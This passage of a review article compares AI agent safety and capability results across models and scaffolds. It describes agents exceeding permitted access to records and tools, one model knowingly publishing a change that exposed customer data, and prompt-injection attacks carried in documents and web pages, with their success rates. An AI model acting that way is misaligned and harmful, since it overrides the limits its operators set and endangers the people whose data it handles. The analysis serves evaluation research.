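| Qwen3.8-27B | 47.8% | 51.9% | 42.8% | 46.9% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8% | 24.3% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 70.4% | – | 66.5% | 64.1% |
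| GPT-5.6-Sol | 60.8% | 63.6% | – | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.2% | – | 52.8% | 50.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | – | 20.9% | 23.7% | 27.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% | 77.0% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 39.6% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |

In Codex, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol both completed 97.2% of the twins, but GPT-5.6-Sol's rate of harm on the risky tasks was 39.3 pp higher. Incompetence can't explain that gap. GPT-5.6-Sol ran at low reasoning effort in Codex, but it did only slightly better at medium effort in Mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. The gap is between 28 and 41 pp in all four scaffolds that ran both models, which is good evidence that the models themselves differ.

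GLM-5.3's safety depends far more on the scaffold. It did harm on 28.4% of tasks in Mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% in Codex, though it completed 96.2% of the twins in both. Someone who tested it only in Mini-SWE-agent would have judged it as safe as Claude Opus 4.8, but in Codex it was the third worst of nine models.

Feng and colleagues conclude that scaffold choice matters more for stronger models than for weaker ones. They count the two Qwen3.5 models as weak, and report that the other models more often do harm on a task in one scaffold but not in another. Their conclusion may hold for individual tasks, but the totals offer little support for it. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold is 8 and 11 percentage points for the two weak models, and 6 to 15 points for the strong models other than GLM-5.3.

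A model that does harm on about 90% of tasks also has little room to get worse. Measured in odds, Qwen3.5-4B varies more between scaffolds than any of the strong models except GLM-5.3. Its scores also partly reflect how the test was built. Feng and colleagues tuned the tasks with Qwen3.5-4B in Mini-SWE-agent, aiming for harm on the risky version and success on the twin, so a harm rate near 100% is expected for that combination.

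Feng and colleagues switched off Claude Code's permission checks and Codex's approval steps and built-in sandbox so that the agents could work without a human. The results therefore don't show how safe either agent is with these protections on. A customer who keeps them on may see less harm or less finished work.

### How much depends on the model

Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, crossed four models with three general-purpose scaffolds. Each of their 128 cases combines a harmless job with a malicious instruction in something the agent handles along the way, such as a document or a web page. They ran every case three times and obtained these attack success rates:

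| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |

The attack success rate for GLM-5.2 was more than four times as high in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. The model completed at least 93% of the harmless tasks in every scaffold, so its low rate in Nanobot isn't the result of abandoning tasks. MiniMax M3 was the safest model in OpenClaw and Hermes, but GLM-5.2 was the safest in Nanobot. A judge model graded the runs, and in a sample of 360 it agreed with fixed checks on attack success 90% of the time. Labelling errors at that rate are unlikely to produce a difference of 42 percentage points.

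In this grid, the model accounts for about 66% of the variance, the scaffold for 18.5%, and the interaction between them for 15.5%, which includes any noise that remains after three runs. The same calculation for the three scaffolds in V³AST-Bench that ran all 11 models attributes about 97% of the variance to the model. The model's share is much higher there partly because the 11 models range from very weak to very strong, and partly because the calculation leaves out Codex, where GLM-5.3 did so badly.

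*Trojan Horse* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, swapped models between agents and likewise concludes that the model mainly determines safety and the scaffold only adjusts it. This is a fair summary of both grids but a poor guide to using GLM-5.3 in Codex, because the share is an average over many pairings and that pairing is an exception. By contrast, *AgentHazard* (2026) reports that a given model's safety varies substantially between scaffolds for agents that operate computers.

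Comparisons of finished products often can't separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. *HarnessSafe* (2026) reports attack success rates of 4.0% for Codex with GPT-5.6-Sol and 10.8% for Hermes with Kimi K3. Both the model and the scaffold differ, so the gap could come from either. A buyer choosing between those two agents doesn't need to know the cause, but a developer who wants to fix the worse one does. *HarnessSafe* therefore adds an experiment that keeps Claude Code as the scaffold and changes only the model.

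### Violations that final answers hide

The scaffold can also change how an agent reaches an answer without changing the answer. An agent might produce a correct financial summary after opening customer files it had no permission to read. A grader that checks only the summary would label the run safe.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test called HarnessAudit to catch such cases. It has 210 tasks in eight areas, including finance, healthcare and software. The users' requests are harmless, but each task limits which tools and records the agents may use, and includes plausible records that they may not use. Software logs every tool call, every record opened and every message between agents. After the run, it compares the logs with rules that the agents never saw. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means no violations.

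In all ten combinations of model and scaffold, agents did worst at accessing only the records they were permitted to. They typically chose a reasonable tool and then used it on the wrong file or customer. Dividing the work among several agents also made violations more common. The score for tool use fell from 0.91 with a single agent to 0.64 with a team, and the score for access to records fell from 0.85 to 0.63. Part of these drops may be because a team has more separate permissions to break.

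Three of the models ran both in OpenClaw and in their own developer's scaffold. Their average scores for staying within the rules were:

| Model | OpenClaw | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.34 | 0.43 (Claude Code) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.53 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 0.34 (Codex) |

All three models also completed more of their tasks in the developer's scaffold, so completion rates alone would not have revealed that GPT-5.4 broke more rules there. Liu and colleagues attribute the increase in violations to the larger number of actions GPT-5.4 took in Codex. This is plausible, because violations rose with the number of actions across the whole test, but the team did not test the explanation by limiting GPT-5.4 to fewer actions.

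### When an average hides opposite effects

The average change across those three models is only +0.02, although each changed by at least 0.09. Reporting only the average would suggest that using the developer's scaffold makes no difference. The average also combines results from two replacement scaffolds: Claude Code, which improved both Claude models, and Codex, which made GPT-5.4 worse.

This can happen with a single scaffold too. When Lee and colleagues used a fixed rewording of their chemistry requests, ChemToolAgent changed the attack success rate of the four models by +16, +6, −16 and −2 pp, an average of +1. With 50 requests per cell, a change of 16 pp is a little under 2 standard errors, so neither of the two large changes is convincing alone. But they differ by 32 pp, or about 2.6 standard errors if we treat the cells as independent. The opposite shifts that Gringras found on sycophancy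 follow the same pattern.

A scaffold can also help a model on some test cases and hurt it on others. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), the same model spotted a malicious coding project in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code and 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI, but it did better in Copilot CLI on a variant of the attack. A test with equal numbers of both cases could easily give the two scaffolds similar totals. Publishing results for each model and each type of case, along with the average, avoids this problem and requires no extra runs.

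### Looking for the part that matters

Lee and colleagues tested whether switching off parts of two scaffolds, STELLA and Biomni, changed the success rate of the adaptive attack. For GPT-5.5, the rate was 2% for the bare model and 54% in STELLA. Without external tools, the STELLA rate was 52%, and without memory it was 56%. In Biomni, the rate was 56% with tools and 60% without.

These results suggest that tools and memory are not the main cause. They don't rule tools out entirely, because STELLA needs its code interpreter to produce a final response and kept it throughout. The system prompts, the repeated calls to the model and the way the scaffolds divide up a task remain possible causes. Removing one of these can break the agent, and repairing the agent introduces another change.

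Transcripts can suggest a cause, but it still needs to be tested. The Codex prompt tells the agent to keep going until it has completely resolved the request. In one run that Feng and colleagues describe, Kimi-K3 recognised that a change would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but then cited the instruction to work autonomously and published the change. In another run, the same model in the same scaffold reasoned that the instruction did not excuse ignoring safety, and stopped.

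The instruction in Codex, which Mini-SWE-agent lacks, is not enough to make most models much less safe. Eight other models ran in both scaffolds, and none of their rates differed by more than about 5 pp. Three were safer in Codex and five were less safe, with an average difference of +0.8 pp. GLM-5.3 may be unusually responsive to the instruction, which could explain its 77% in Codex.

The sampling settings also differ. Mini-SWE-agent ran GLM-5.3 at temperature zero, while Codex left the temperature to the provider. Rerunning GLM-5.3 in Codex with only the instruction removed would show how much the instruction affects the results.

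It is easier to isolate a part that the researchers added themselves. Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, built a safety wrapper, a small scaffold that can go around any chat model. It screens requests with keyword rules, adds safety instructions, marks outside documents as untrusted and checks the output. The researchers switched it on and off around six models, and ran 225 attack items once in each condition:

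| Model | Unsafe without wrapper | Unsafe with wrapper | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 12.9% | 7.1% | 0.035 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2% | 3.6% | 0.036 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3% | 4.4% | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.21 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.0% | 4.9% | 0.65 |

The differences were not significant for four of the six models. The other two results are weak evidence because they come from 18 comparisons with no correction for multiple testing. If the wrapper had no effect and the tests were independent, at least two significant results would occur about 23% of the time.

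Khan and colleagues take the results to suggest that the wrapper helps most where the bare model is weakest. They may be right, but a small test can also detect improvement most easily in the weakest models. Claude Haiku 4.5's drop from 9 unsafe responses to 2 was not statistically significant, even though it was proportionally larger than MAI Code's drop from 29 to 16. The test was too small to rule out a benefit for the stronger models.

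In an earlier round, the wrapper appeared to reduce how often GPT-5.3-Codex followed instructions hidden in documents, from 18% to 10%. Most of that difference came from errors by the grader, which had counted some summaries that only mentioned the hidden instruction. After Khan and colleagues corrected the grader and used new test items, the model followed none of the instructions with or without the wrapper.

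Their most informative experiment changed a single clause in the wrapper's message to the model. When the keyword rules found nothing suspicious, the wrapper told the model that it had detected no sign of harm and asked it to complete the task. On harmful requests disguised to get past the rules, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 0% of tool tasks without the wrapper and 16% with it. MAI Code went from 12% to 28%. Rewording the clause to remove this assurance lowered the rates to 0% and 8%. Only the clause changed in that last step, so it probably caused the increase, although each rate comes from one run of 25 tasks. The rewording also made the models refuse more harmless tool tasks.

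## Capability tests of the same models under different scaffolds

Developers' safety policies often set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack with little human help. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards. The thresholds apply to the model's best performance, so an evaluator who tests it in a weak scaffold will underestimate the risk. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the score an evaluator measures and the score the same model could reach in a better set-up.

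The same model's score can differ widely between set-ups. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) describes earlier work in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62% with heavy elicitation.

Evaluators can also mistake a better scaffold for a better model. Suppose a company sets its threshold at 50% on a set of hacking tasks. Last year's model scored 40% in a basic scaffold, and this year's scores 55% in a better one, so the company concludes that the new model has crossed the threshold. A bridging run might show that the old model also scores 55% in the new scaffold. In that case, the models are equally capable, and the company has been selling access to a model above its threshold for a year.

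Researchers disagree about how often scaffolds matter this much. Most of their evidence comes from coding, web research and office work. Dangerous tasks may differ, but many also need long series of tool calls, so scaffolds could well fail in the same ways.

### Evidence for large effects

*Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many models in more than one scaffold and records the cost of each run. The data cover 18 models on eight benchmarks. In the most extreme cases, switching from HAL's general-purpose scaffold to one built for the benchmark gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. On GAIA, a test of general-assistant tasks such as web research and reading files, two models had only a 58% chance of staying in the same order when the scaffold changed. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, the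 order mostly stayed the same.

They also fitted a regression to the scores. Price and benchmark together explained about 52% of the variance, and adding the scaffold raised this share by more than adding the model did.

Zhang and colleagues draw on the same leaderboard when they argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in a scaffold called SWE-agent but 34% in HAL's general-purpose one. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. They also ran their own crossed experiment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per pair:

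| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Switching from the minimal to the full scaffold raised each model's score by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while models using the same scaffold scored within 5 points of each other. The average variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance across models.

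Starace tested five models on GAIA, each in the same three scaffolds. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. It scored 84% in a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 17 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5.

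The 28 pp gap for Opus 4.7 is probably an overestimate. A software fault cut off some Claude runs, mainly in the two scaffolds that plan. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 pp. Leaving them out gives 28 pp, but the fault occurred when a model fetched web pages, so the missing runs may have been on harder questions than average. Some of the gap may also come from the tools rather than the planning, because ReAct had a web browser while the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor.

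*How good is your harness?* found that choosing the best scaffold and choosing the best model gave similar gains on Terminal-Bench 2.0. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, also reports large gaps between scaffolds on that test, but concludes that agents still depend on the model for planning, coding and debugging.

### Evidence for small effects

In February 2026, METR tested whether its general-purpose scaffolds were lowering models' scores. METR measures a *time horizon*, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Codex and in METR's own Triframe. Triframe is more elaborate than ReAct because, before each step, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and several others rate the proposals.

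METR then recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of them, and Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant, though the second leans towards Triframe. These percentages indicate how confident we can be about which scaffold is better, not how much better it is. A figure near 50% could mean that two scaffolds are equally good or that the test is too noisy to tell them apart. METR concluded that the choice of scaffold doesn't make a huge difference for these two models. Some earlier tests with other Claude and GPT models had suggested the same.

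*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds. Token use per solved task differed by a factor of about 40.

Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds nearly the same system prompt and the same four sets of working instructions, which made the scaffolds more alike than they would be in normal use. Scaffolds usually differ in their prompts too, so the result mostly concerns tools, memory and control loops.

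*What Does a Harness Buy?* is better evidence for small effects because it compared every change of scaffold with a repeat of the same run. It ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which offers the model a single command-line tool. On 45 hard repair tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating the run, while changing the model altered 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of twelve comparisons between two scaffolds ruled out a difference of more than 5 percentage points.

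*MedicalHarness* falls between the two groups. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, and the scaffold and interaction together accounted for about a quarter. That share rose to 40% on questions about long patient histories.

### Similar models and weak scaffolds

Much of the disagreement comes from which models and scaffolds the researchers chose. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, which keeps the variance between models small. Adding a fourth model that scored 20 percentage points below the average of the others in each scaffold would reduce their ratio from 7.8 to about 0.2. This doesn't refute their claim, which they restrict to models of comparable ability, but it does mean that the 7.8 can't be treated as a general fact about agents. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a benchmark in which scores spanned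 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold and 4.9 points across five scaffolds with one model.

The weakest scaffold in a study has a similar influence. Zhang and colleagues' minimal scaffold had no way to shorten a long history, retry a failed tool call or check the result. Excluding that scaffold would lower their ratio to about 3.3. Gundlach and colleagues warn that their results are relative to HAL's general-purpose scaffold, in which the model must write Python code for every action. Against a baseline with no tools, the other scaffolds would have looked even better.

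A simple scaffold can still perform well. ReAct and mini-SWE-agent are both very simple, and they kept up with commercial products. The large losses seem to occur when a scaffold keeps the model from finishing work it could have completed. In *MedicalHarness*, the share of runs that ended with an answer varied by as much as 54 pp between scaffolds with the same model. On questions that every scaffold answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 pp. The ZeroClaw scaffold hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 runs on clinical calculations with a Qwen model.

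*Finding the Right Fit* describes several failures of this kind. The scaffold PI puts no default time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs got stuck on a final command that never returned. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action. This rule ended 48 runs by Kimi K3, which kept calling an editing tool without the text it was supposed to insert. In one of those runs, Kimi had already worked out a design that succeeded in two other scaffolds.

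The code that connects a scaffold to a test can lower scores even more. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. METR checked for such problems by reading transcripts of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's own scaffolds. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them.

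When *MedicalHarness* switched off summaries of earlier steps under its tight text limit, a Qwen model hit the limit in 67 of 72 runs on browser tasks, and its success rate fell by 39 percentage points. Removing the summaries made no clear difference on clinical calculations, so a developer who tested only short tasks like these would miss the benefit of summaries on longer ones.

### Specialised scaffolds

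HAL mostly compared a general scaffold with one built for the benchmark, whereas METR compared general scaffolds with commercial coding tools that were not built for its tasks. This could explain part of the difference between their results. Most of the specialised scaffolds in HAL improved accuracy, although some did so by using many more tokens.

A scaffold can be specialised for a model as well as for a task. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) gives Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores for two models in Terminus-2, a general scaffold, and in Terminus-Kira, which was tuned for Claude Opus 4.6. Switching to Terminus-Kira raised Opus 4.6 from 62.9% to 74.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 68.5% to 74.8%, which cut Gemini's lead from 5.6 percentage points to 0.1.

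Whether an evaluator should count gains from specialisation depends on how the scaffold achieves them. A higher score is relevant to risk if the scaffold helps a model search for software flaws, because an attacker could build something similar, but not if the scaffold only exploits a quirk of the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that some of HAL's specialised scaffolds may be overfitted in this way.

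### Price, time and tokens

Gundlach and colleagues' regression controls for price, so it measures how accurate an agent is for its price. Suppose a large model scores 80% at $10 per task and a small one scores 60% at $1, and that a tenfold increase in price usually goes with 20 percentage points more accuracy. After the control for price, the two models look equally good. This is useful for finding the agent with the most accuracy per dollar, but a safety evaluator wants to know what the large model can do, and the regression attributes its whole lead to price. The control can also hide a scaffold's effect if the scaffold works by using more tokens, so it is unclear how the effects of model and scaffold would compare without it.

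The regression also gives scaffolds an advantage. Most scaffolds in HAL appear on only one benchmark, so a scaffold's term can match its performance on that benchmark. Each model has a single term for all eight benchmarks, so if a model is excellent at coding and poor at browsing, its term can only reflect the average. For both reasons, the finding that scaffolds explain more variance is weaker evidence about capability than it sounds.

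Time limits can produce a large score gap between scaffolds that shrinks or disappears when agents get more time. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 20 percentage points higher in one scaffold than in another under Terminal-Bench's standard time limits. A longer limit closed that gap and reduced the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini from 30 points to 5. The slower scaffold had mostly been running out of time, and more than half of all failed attempts under the standard limits were timeouts.

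Giving an agent more resources doesn't always raise its score. METR worried that Claude Code needed more tokens than ReAct, so it raised Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, but the time horizon barely changed. Still, an attacker can usually run an agent for longer than a benchmark allows, so a score from a short time limit is a poor estimate of the worst case.

The 40-fold difference in token use that Vats and Golev report probably overstates the difference in cost. By their figures, the Goose scaffold used only about 750 tokens per turn with one model. An agent normally has to reread its instructions and history on every turn, and in *What Does a Harness Buy?* even mini-SWE-agent sent about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with each step. Goose's count may therefore leave out repeated text that the counts for the other two scaffolds include. *What Does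 a Harness Buy?* calculated costs from list prices and found that the most expensive scaffold cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest with one model, but less than 10% more with some others.

### Too few tasks to tell

Vats and Golev's differences of 0 to 8 pp are estimates from 50 tasks, and the true differences could be larger. The largest estimate has a 95% interval of 0 to 18 pp. According to *What Does a Harness Buy?*, a comparison on 45 tasks has only about an even chance of detecting a difference of 13 pp, while one on 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 pp.

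Small samples can create apparent effects as well as hide real ones. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, *What Does a Harness Buy?* found the three scaffolds within 0.2 pp of each other in a first run of the larger task set. In the second run, two of them differed by a statistically significant 3.4 pp, but over both runs combined the difference was 1.8 pp and not significant. Zhang and colleagues count six changes in the order of their models between scaffolds, out of nine possible. Many of the gaps behind those changes are under 3 pp on 100 tasks, so several of the six could easily be due to chance.

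Some large scaffold effects are too consistent to dismiss as chance. On the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 in each of two runs in OpenCode, but only 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent. On the larger and easier set, its scores in the two scaffolds differed by less than 2 percentage points. An evaluator who relied on the average result would have missed the 14-point gap on the hard tasks, which are often the ones that matter for a safety threshold.

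### Models trained in their own scaffolds

A developer can train a model inside its own product, which might give the model an advantage there that it doesn't have in general scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this may be why Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. They have no data on how Anthropic trained the models, so this is speculation.

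Training in one scaffold can make a model dependent on it. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's transcripts lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the same models before fine-tuning varied far less. The evidence is mixed on whether current commercial models depend on their developers' scaffolds. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites a finding that proprietary models perform best in their developers' own agents. But Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard repair tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude Opus 5 on two of three benchmarks, but OpenAI's Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra.

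METR's test does not rule out a training effect, because it used the general GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI made for coding agents. METR thinks it plausible that GPT-5-Codex would be much better at using Codex, but doubts that it would more than double the time horizon. Even a smaller increase could matter for a safety threshold.

Codex and Claude Code may also have done poorly because their makers designed them for people who check in on the work, which has little to do with the models' abilities. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted, although no user was there. Extra instructions might have improved its score.

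### One common scaffold or the best of many

Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides are trying to measure different things. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing models under one reference set-up and comparing complete agents answer different questions. Two scores are useful for capability tests. The *fixed-scaffold score* is a model's score in one scaffold that the evaluator uses for every model. The *best-scaffold score* is the model's highest score across the scaffolds tried.

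The results of *Finding the Right Fit* on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 show how far apart these can be:

| Model | Fixed: OpenHands | Fixed: PI | Best of those tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57% | 30% | 57% (OpenHands) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 60% | 60% (PI) |
| GLM-5.3 | 41% | 32% | 43% (DeepSeek Harness) |
| Kimi K3 | 11% | 11% | 29% (openJiuwen) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3% | 6% | 10% (DeepSeek Harness) |

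Claude leads GPT by 8 pp when both models run in OpenHands, but GPT leads by 30 pp when both run in PI. Comparing each model's best score, GPT leads by 3 pp, or two tasks, which is close to a tie. An evaluator who tested only in PI would underestimate Claude's ability by at least 27 pp, while these data show no underestimate for GPT.

A fixed scaffold suits comparisons between models, especially when a developer wants to know whether a new release has improved. The scaffold's average effect cancels out, and the evaluator needs only one run of the test per model, plus repeats. But the result applies only to that scaffold, and the comparison is unfair if one of the models was trained in that scaffold or the scaffold was tuned for one of them. Using two or three very different scaffolds and publishing each result is safer than relying on one. For a model that will run in a single known product,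 Gundlach and colleagues recommend fixing that product's scaffold.

The best score across scaffolds suits decisions about risk, since a dangerous capability exists if the model shows it in any scaffold that an attacker could plausibly use. That score is still only a lower bound on the model's capability, because nobody can try every scaffold and even a good one can leave room for more elicitation. For example, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* raised Opus 4.6's Terminal-Bench score in the Terminus-Kira scaffold from 74.7% to 79.4% by having it attempt each task five times and using another model to pick the best attempt.

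Taking the highest of several scores introduces an error in the other direction. If five scaffolds are equally good and run noise has a standard deviation of 3 pp, the highest of the five scores will be about 3.5 pp too high on average. Rerunning the winning scaffold and reporting only the new runs removes this error. The error is at least cautious when evaluators check a score against a safety threshold, but it can distort comparisons between models. If evaluators tried one model in ten equally good scaffolds and an identical model in two, the first would appear to score about 3 pp higher.

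Unequal effort can also distort comparisons. According to Starace, METR's original work on time horizons spent two to three weeks of engineering on tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and used lighter elicitation for the rest. METR treats the published horizons as reasonable lower bounds, which is fair for each model separately. But the difference between two lower bounds could be larger or smaller than the difference between the models.

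An evaluator can't assume that the elicitation gap will shrink as models improve. On the harder questions, the strongest Claude model gained the most from the planning scaffolds, at least when the cut-off runs were left out, although Starace had predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. However, *Finding the Right Fit* notes that *Harness-Bench* found weaker models more sensitive. Until this is settled, a developer whose model scores just below a threshold has good reason to try more scaffolds before concluding that the model is below it.

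A best-scaffold score can also go out of date while the weights stay the same. Zhang and colleagues report that an automated search for better scaffolds raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. If a developer compares a new model's best score with an old model's best score from a year earlier, the difference includes a year of progress in scaffolds. Running the old model in the newest scaffolds removes that progress from the comparison and shows whether the old model is now also above the threshold.

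## The same model measured again by another team or on another framework

When two teams test identical weights and get different scores, the difference comes from chance or the test set-up, not from the model. If the gap is bigger than two runs of an unchanged test would produce, the repeat measurement directly shows how much the set-up can change a score.

Chance alone can produce a fairly large gap between two teams' scores for the same model. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. The score for an unchanged agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run picked, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs will differ by more than 4 points about one time in twenty. If one team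 reports 70% and another 73%, with one run each, the difference may be due to chance.

### Three institutes test one open model

In autumn 2024, government institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore each tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes wanted to learn about the testing rather than about Llama, so it used public tests that were probably too easy for the model.

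On the school maths test, all three teams put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, but the US measured 96.4% and Singapore 89.9%. The teams then exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found that they differed in how they extracted answers and how many tokens they allowed for the reasoning. After they aligned both, Singapore's score was 96.2%. Most of the original gap probably came from correct solutions that Singapore's software had misread or cut short. The UK measured 94.8%, and its gap to the US may be noise or a smaller difference in set-up.

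The teams probably could not have found the cause of the difference from the percentages alone, because a wrong answer and one the extraction code failed to read both count as zero. With the logs, a reviewer can find the questions that one team marked right and the other marked wrong. An output that stops mid-sentence points to the token limit, while a correct answer marked wrong points to the extraction code.

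The second test asks questions about a passage of text, some of which the passage doesn't answer. Here the teams wrote different prompts on purpose:

| Institute | Worked examples | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Step-by-step reasoning, detailed rules | 82.7 |

(F1 combines the share of the model's answer that is right with the share of the right answer that the model gave.) The US team had also spent extra time tuning its prompt for this test. The 9.4-point gap between the UK and the US therefore reflects differences in reasoning, instructions and effort, and the three scores don't show how much each contributed.

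Debugging would not make these scores agree, because none of the teams had made a mistake. The Network responded by reporting the spread of scores across prompting strategies. The institutes could reasonably agree on one score for maths. On the reading test, 73.3 is closer to what someone using a basic prompt would get, while 82.7 is the better estimate of what the model can do.

### The third exercise

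The Network's third exercise, in 2025, moved on to testing agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. In one, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks included opportunities to commit fraud or leak private data, and the participating institutes labelled the transcripts. In the other, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on hacking tasks and varied the settings.

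The first strand of UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* shows how much results can depend on who reads a transcript. The two judge models disagreed with human annotators about 23% and 28% of the time on average. Some of the disagreement was over definitions. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, human annotators failed it for partial compliance, while some judge models passed it because it hadn't finished.

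Translation also affected the scores. When the user's request was harmless, both models scored better in Farsi than in English, even if a document or web page contained a malicious instruction. The Canadian team doubted that the models were more careful in Farsi, because the translated tools failed more often and the models seemed less able to follow the malicious instructions. The team therefore expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

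In the hacking strand, Models E and F attempted each task ten times with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Changing the prompt had no statistically significant effect, but the intervals were wide, so this is weak evidence that prompts don't matter. On InterCode, a set of 79 tasks, Model E's success rate fell from 67.5% to 62.0% with one alternative prompt, and Model F's fell from 56.5% to 50.8% with another.

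Removing a single tool also had no significant effect, but the agents could often work around the change. Without the Python tool, they ran Python from the command line. Token use on InterCode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. The experiment shows that an agent can manage without one way of running Python, but it provides little evidence about how an agent would perform without Python at all.

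In the report's detailed results, Model E did worse at high temperatures, while Model F hardly changed. (The report's list of key findings swaps the two models, apparently by mistake.) On InterCode, Model E's average score was 39% lower at a temperature of 1.15 than at 0.55. But the models' other sampling settings also differed. Model F's settings restricted each draw to the 64 most probable tokens and dropped the least probable of those, while Model E's had no such restriction. The apparent interaction between model and temperature may therefore be an interaction between temperature and the token restriction.

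Transcripts were useful for checking apparent causes. Model E hit the token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, the harder set of tasks, but doubling the limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. The transcripts showed that Model E often repeated the same reasoning from one step to the next, and more tokens only let it repeat itself further. An evaluator therefore can't tell how much a limit lowered the score from the number of runs that hit it. Longer time limits did help on Terminal-Bench.

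A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The search can't establish whether the faults caused the failures, but in one task, four of ten attempts clearly failed because the prompt referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py".

A judge model also flagged problems with internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hard InterCode tasks and in very few of the easy ones. Perhaps agents look online more often when they are stuck. But some of these tasks may be "hard" mainly because the test machine could not reach a file they require.

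### Two pipelines for the same scenarios

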